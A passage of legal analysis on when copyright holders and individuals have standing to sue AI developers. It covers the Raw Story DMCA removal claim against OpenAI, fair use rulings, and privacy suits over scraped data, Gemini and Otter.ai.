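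The ruling appears to concern the proposed complaint of November 2024, not the original. The Second Circuit vacated the judgment and sent the case back "with directions to grant leave to amend the complaint". Raw Story reported that the judges found McMahon was wrong to refuse an amendment. To review that refusal, they had to ask whether the new allegations would be enough for standing. The original complaint had also mentioned copies, but the publishers emphasised infringement during extraction when they sought to amend.

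Wesley's reasoning helps the publishers more with damages than with an injunction. To get an injunction, they would probably need to show that OpenAI is still extracting their articles this way, or that keeping the existing copies continues to harm them.

### Would the harm have been the same with the names left on?

Jacobs objected that the publishers would have suffered the same alleged harm if the CMI had stayed attached. According to The Intercept, OpenAI could have set the Newspaper program to keep the author and title. Even then, the program would have copied the article, and OpenAI would have trained on it without paying.

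The objection concerns causation as well as injury. In California v. Texas (2021), a health insurance case, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to trace their injury to the conduct they alleged was unlawful. Section 1202 forbids removing CMI, not copying. Jacobs's argument resembles McMahon's point that OpenAI could copy an article with its CMI intact without violating the section.

On the publishers' account, however, the developers copied the works and removed the author names and copyright notices in a single act. If a man climbs into a garden to take the owner's nameplate, his trespass injures the owner even though he could have trespassed without taking it. By the same reasoning, copying can injure a publisher even if the developer could have copied the work with its notices intact. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to require a perfect match between injury and legal claim.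 In Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group (1978), it declined to require a link between the plaintiffs' injury and the constitutional right they asserted, except in taxpayer suits.

The majority's position is easier to defend for Dragnet, which cannot copy an article's text and keep the author and title. For Newspaper, Jacobs has a stronger case that the copying and the removal were separate choices. His objection also highlights the odd result that publishers can rely on an injury from copying without the registration that an infringement claim would normally need. But the copying occurred whether or not the works were registered, and the overlap with infringement might be a better reason to limit damages than to deny standing.

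### What the publishers still have to prove

McMahon had not decided whether OpenAI violated section 1202. OpenAI had argued that the statute did not allow the publishers to sue and that they had not met the double knowledge requirement. It said that deleting a byline from a private dataset cannot "conceal" anything from the public and does not help ChatGPT's users infringe. But Stein has already allowed CIR's removal claim to proceed on substantially the same allegations, so Raw Story's new complaint has a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. In December 2025, Stein also allowed a removal claim by Ziff Davis, a digital media publisher (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*).

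The Second Circuit's decision also weakens an argument Gibson Dunn made in April 2026. The firm relied on McMahon's ruling to contend that plaintiffs lack standing to sue developers under section 1201 of the DMCA for bypassing access controls. Ziff Davis lost a section 1201 claim for a different reason. Stein held that the instructions on its websites telling bots not to collect the content were not a technological measure that controls access, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported.

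Fair use may be a bigger obstacle for the publishers than either of these points. In Kadrey v. Meta, authors sued in California over Meta's training of its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria held in March 2025 that they had standing to claim that Meta had removed CMI from their books, because the alleged injury was closely related to infringement. In June, he ruled that Meta's training on the books was fair use. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* notes that the authors had no evidence that AI-generated text would flood the market and reduce their sales. Meta's use of pirated copies did not change the result. Although the authors still had standing, Chhabria then rejected the DMCA claim too, because the training did not infringe their copyrights and Meta therefore could not have removed the CMI to hide or assist an infringement.

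Stein now faces the same question. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked him to rule in its favour without a trial in five news cases, including those of The Intercept, the Daily News and CIR (*Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Raw Story's case, then still on appeal, is not one of the five. In November, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). If he finds that training on news articles is fair use and follows Chhabria on the DMCA, Raw Story and AlterNet could lose their removal claim soon after regaining the right to bring it. They might still argue that the missing CMI helped to hide infringement in ChatGPT's answers, but they have not yet found an answer that copies one of their articles.

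## When is the use of personal data to train or run an AI system an injury?

Raw Story revived its case by pointing to copies that OpenAI had allegedly made without permission. Copying alone is a much weaker basis for claiming injury when a person objects that an AI company has used photographs of her children, her medical history or a recording of her voice. American courts have never treated every unwanted use of information about someone as a wrong. She has to show that the use resembles an invasion of privacy that people could traditionally sue over.

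### Three suits over scraped data

In P.M. v. OpenAI, filed in federal court in San Francisco on 28 June 2023, sixteen people sued OpenAI and Microsoft. They used their initials, citing death threats against plaintiffs in other suits over the same companies' products. According to Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), P.M. was a software engineer who had posted pictures of his children on Instagram, exchanged messages on dating sites, used his health insurer's web portal and answered technical questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. K.S. was a six-year-old who asked ChatGPT questions through its microphone feature.

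The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had scraped the web, using software to copy posts, photographs and conversations for training. They also objected to the data it collected from ChatGPT's users, such as chats, keystrokes, locations and payment details, and from people using other companies' services with ChatGPT built in. Their examples included Snapchat, Spotify and MyChart, a portal for hospital patients.

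They described several injuries:

- They had lost property, because they had a right to sell their data or keep others from using it. They cited an estimate that one internet user's information is worth $15 to $40.
- OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself. In a 2020 case about Facebook's tracking of people on other websites, the Ninth Circuit had recognised a stake in such profits even for users who never planned to sell their data.
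- They had lost their obscurity. Someone who posts in public expects that hardly anyone will look, and that nobody will collect everything she has ever posted. Such a collection can reveal things that no single post does. Researchers had, for example, analysed public tweets to identify users with mental health problems.
- They had lost control over their data, since people who did not know about the scraping could not make old posts private or ask OpenAI to delete them.
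- They faced future harm. OpenAI could imitate their voices and faces, they said, and P.M. feared that his own answers on Stack Overflow would help to make software engineers obsolete.

No judge ruled on any of this. The plaintiffs withdrew the suit that September and reserved the right to file it again, as Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023) reported.

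Two plaintiffs, A.T. and J.H., brought a similar suit, later renamed Cousart v. OpenAI. Judge Chhabria dismissed it with leave to amend in a two-page ruling on 24 May 2024. He found that the 204-page complaint contained so many distracting allegations that it was "nearly impossible to determine the adequacy of the plaintiffs' legal claims" (Brittain, 2024, *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*). He did not decide whether the plaintiffs had standing or whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken the law.

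The judge in J.L. v. Alphabet dismissed the complaint two weeks later, on 6 June 2024 (Konnath, 2024, *Google Gets Tweaked AI Data-Scraping Complaint Axed*), for a reason taken from Cousart. J.L., a best-selling author and journalist, led a group who accused Google of training its Bard chatbot on content they had posted on social media and Google's platforms, according to Knowing Machines' *J.L. v. Alphabet*. In the order, quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025), the judge relied on the overlap between the two cases in plaintiffs, lawyers and claims, and gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file a new complaint. By December 2024, J.L. had joined a group of authors and artists suing Google for copyright infringement under the same case number.

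### Hospital records without names

An appeals court ruled on standing in Dinerstein v. Google, a case about predictive software rather than generative AI. The University of Chicago and its medical centre gave Google the electronic records of every adult patient treated at the hospital from January 2010 to June 2016, after removing identifying details. The partners wanted to predict future illness and reduce readmissions, as Judge Pallmeyer explained in her trial court opinion, *Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago*. Matt Dinerstein, who had been an inpatient in June 2015, sued for breach of contract, consumer fraud and intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private affairs), among other claims.

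Google did not have Dinerstein's name, but he argued that it could identify him by combining the records with location data from his smartphone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Appeals court rejects data privacy lawsuit against UChicago Medicine, Google*. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit rejected that argument in July 2023 and held that he lacked standing because the hospital had removed the identifying details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Health Predictions Project Beats Privacy Challenge* (2023). The court also changed the trial court's judgment to a dismissal for lack of standing, so the ruling does not settle whether the hospital broke its promises to patients.

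Dinerstein's records reached an outsider, unlike the TransUnion files that never left the company. He still lacked standing, because he could not show that anyone at Google knew the records were his. The decision therefore protects a developer that trains on properly anonymised records much more than one that trains on web pages full of names.

### A shopper's mouse movements

The leading case in the Ninth Circuit, where OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, concerns a pet-supply website that used Microsoft's Clarity program. Clarity records clicks, mouse movements and scrolling so that the shop can replay each visit. Ashley Popa, who visited the site, sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law and for intrusion upon seclusion. Judge Jed Rakoff, sitting temporarily with the appeals court, wrote its opinion. He had found an injury in The Intercept's case six months earlier.

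Rakoff (2025), in *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*, held that a plaintiff must name a specific privacy wrong that courts traditionally recognised and show that her own experience resembles it. There was "no free-roaming privacy right" at common law, the body of law that judges built up case by case. There were four separate wrongs:

1. intruding on someone's seclusion
2. publicising private facts
3. using a person's name or likeness
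4. publicity that puts a person in a false light

Popa relied on the first two, both of which require something highly offensive to a reasonable person. A standard legal treatise gives the example of a man who spends two weeks photographing his neighbour's bedroom through a telescope. Microsoft learned, at most, Popa's taste in pet products and the name of her street. Rakoff compared this to a shop assistant watching which aisles are popular, but said the same software might be offensive if it captured medical or financial information.

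Popa's best argument was that Pennsylvania had already decided that this kind of interception invades privacy, and that earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, including one after TransUnion, Jones v. Ford, had treated the violation of such a statute as an injury. Rakoff read those cases narrowly. The cars in Jones had allegedly downloaded and permanently stored all the text messages on their owners' phones, which is far more intrusive than watching someone shop. He also cited a decision holding that the government does not injure a person merely by keeping illegally obtained records.

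Rakoff's opinion in Popa seems stricter than his ruling for The Intercept. He had written in the earlier ruling that authors' interests evolve, but in Popa he quoted the Supreme Court's warning against relying on "contemporary, evolving beliefs" about who may sue. The opinions can be reconciled, because in both he looked for a specific, long-recognized wrong to compare with the alleged injury. Publishers can make that comparison more easily than internet users, because intrusion upon seclusion must be offensive and copyright infringement need not be.

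Judges have since rejected several of the injuries in the P.M. complaint, though in cases about website tracking rather than AI. One man alleged that a publisher had taken away his control over data about his health-related searches. The court found no common-law analogue for that loss and found a bare allegation of anxiety insufficient, according to Inside Class Actions' *Sensitive Search Terms Not Enough to Establish Article III Standing Under Popa* (2026). In a hotel website case, the judge limited the 2020 Facebook ruling on unjust enrichment to sensitive and personal information (Joachim, *California Court Dismisses Amended Complaint in Hotel Website Wiretapping Suit*, 2026). Another court required plaintiffs who alleged a loss of value to show that their data had lost value or that they had meant to sell it, according to Duane Morris' *Recent Decisions Strengthen Defense Playbook*.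 An average price of $15 to $40 per user would not meet that requirement.

### What the AI tool actually did

Two judges in San Jose applied these ideas to AI assistants in the summer of 2026 and reached different results. In Thele v. Google, two users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where it could read their private communications. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July for lack of standing. Wen, a lawyer writing for Inside Class Actions, explains that the users had listed the kinds of sensitive information that Gemini "could have" seen, but nothing of theirs that it did see. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that Wise noted they had not observed Gemini using their data, for example through targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions.

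Users cannot easily tell which of their emails Gemini has processed, because only Google has that information. In the GitHub case, Judge Tigar had excused the programmers from supplying details that only the companies possessed, but those programmers could at least show Copilot reproducing other people's code. The Gemini users had no comparable evidence, and a judge who accepted their complaint would have to accept one from almost any Gmail user.

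Wise also held that the users could not seek an injunction, because they could remove the risk by turning the feature off. This reasoning works for account holders but is weaker for someone who emails a Gmail address from another service and has no such setting. The users filed a new complaint in August.

Otter.ai sells software that joins online meetings and transcribes them. Justin Brewer sued the company in 2025, alleging that it had secretly recorded one of his confidential conversations, and the court later combined his suit with others. The plaintiffs alleged that Otter recorded people without everyone's consent and used the conversations to train its models. Otter replied that they had suffered no concrete injury and that it was only providing a service to the meeting's host, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026).

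Judge Eumi Lee disagreed in August 2026. She found it plausible that Otter.ai had injured the plaintiffs by recording, transcribing and retaining their private conversations without consent (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). The main wiretapping claims and a claim under Illinois's biometric privacy law survived. Unlike the Gemini users, these plaintiffs alleged that the software had captured their own conversations.

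Lee still dismissed some claims on the merits, including those for computer hacking. Several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that they could reasonably expect privacy in their meetings, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

### A post, a chat and a call

Suppose a woman wrote about her divorce on a public forum ten years ago, and a developer scraped the post. Under Popa, she would struggle to call this an intrusion, because anyone could open the page, or a disclosure of private facts, because she disclosed them herself. Her most promising argument is that the post was obscure. Popa did not overrule the Facebook decision, but in that case the company had allegedly built a "cradle-to-grave profile" of each user, and a training set that contains her post among billions of others is not a profile of her. Her case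 would be stronger if the chatbot gathered her old posts and told a stranger about her marriage, because she could then identify the private information, which the programmers in the GitHub case never did.

A plaintiff whose post was used might do better to register the copyright in it and sue as its author. Her standing would then not depend on whether the text was private, though she would still face a fair use defence. J.L.'s case moved towards copyright claims.

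A man who asks a chatbot about his cancer treatment has a stronger privacy claim if the company passes the conversation to an advertiser. The Supreme Court has listed the disclosure of private information among the traditional harms, and medical details are the kind of material Rakoff thought could make a difference. A plaintiff suing Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, gave a similar hypothetical example in which a user asks about liver cancer and later sees advertisements for oncology clinics. The plaintiff dropped the suit in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain*.

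The man would need evidence that the company shared his own chat, since under Thele he cannot base a claim on what it might have shared. The company would cite Dinerstein if it had removed his name and the advertiser could not identify him. He could also lose because only one advertiser saw the chat. The old wrong of publicising private facts requires disclosure to the public, and appeals courts disagree about how closely a modern injury must match it. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, found no injury in a case without public disclosure. The Third Circuit, based in Philadelphia, compares the kind of harm instead, although it has observed that disclosures that stay out of public view seldom humiliate anyone. Rakoff did not choose between these approaches in Popa.

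Whether recording a person's call with an AI service injures her may depend on what she said. Otter supports a claim of injury if she discussed a diagnosis or a dispute at work. If she only asked a shop when it closed, the AI company would cite a 2025 ruling about Talkdesk, whose software allegedly recorded clothing retailers' customer calls. The judge saw "no way" that recording conversations about store hours and purchases could be a concrete injury, and refused leave to amend, according to Inside Class Actions' *Recording of Customer Service Call Not Private or Personal Enough* (2025). An order that includes a credit card number falls between these two examples.

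A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss could still lose standing later. In Cobbs, a tracking case that Duane Morris describes, both named plaintiffs testified that they had not really expected the information to be private, which undermined the court's earlier finding of standing.

A plaintiff who may struggle to show an injury in federal court might prefer a state court. A customer who phoned a Chipotle restaurant has sued SoundHound, the maker of the voice agent that took her call, in California state court under state law only. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, think she probably did so to keep the case there, where the rules on standing can be less strict. If SoundHound moved the suit to federal court and then persuaded the judge that she had no injury, the judge would ordinarily have to send it back to state court.
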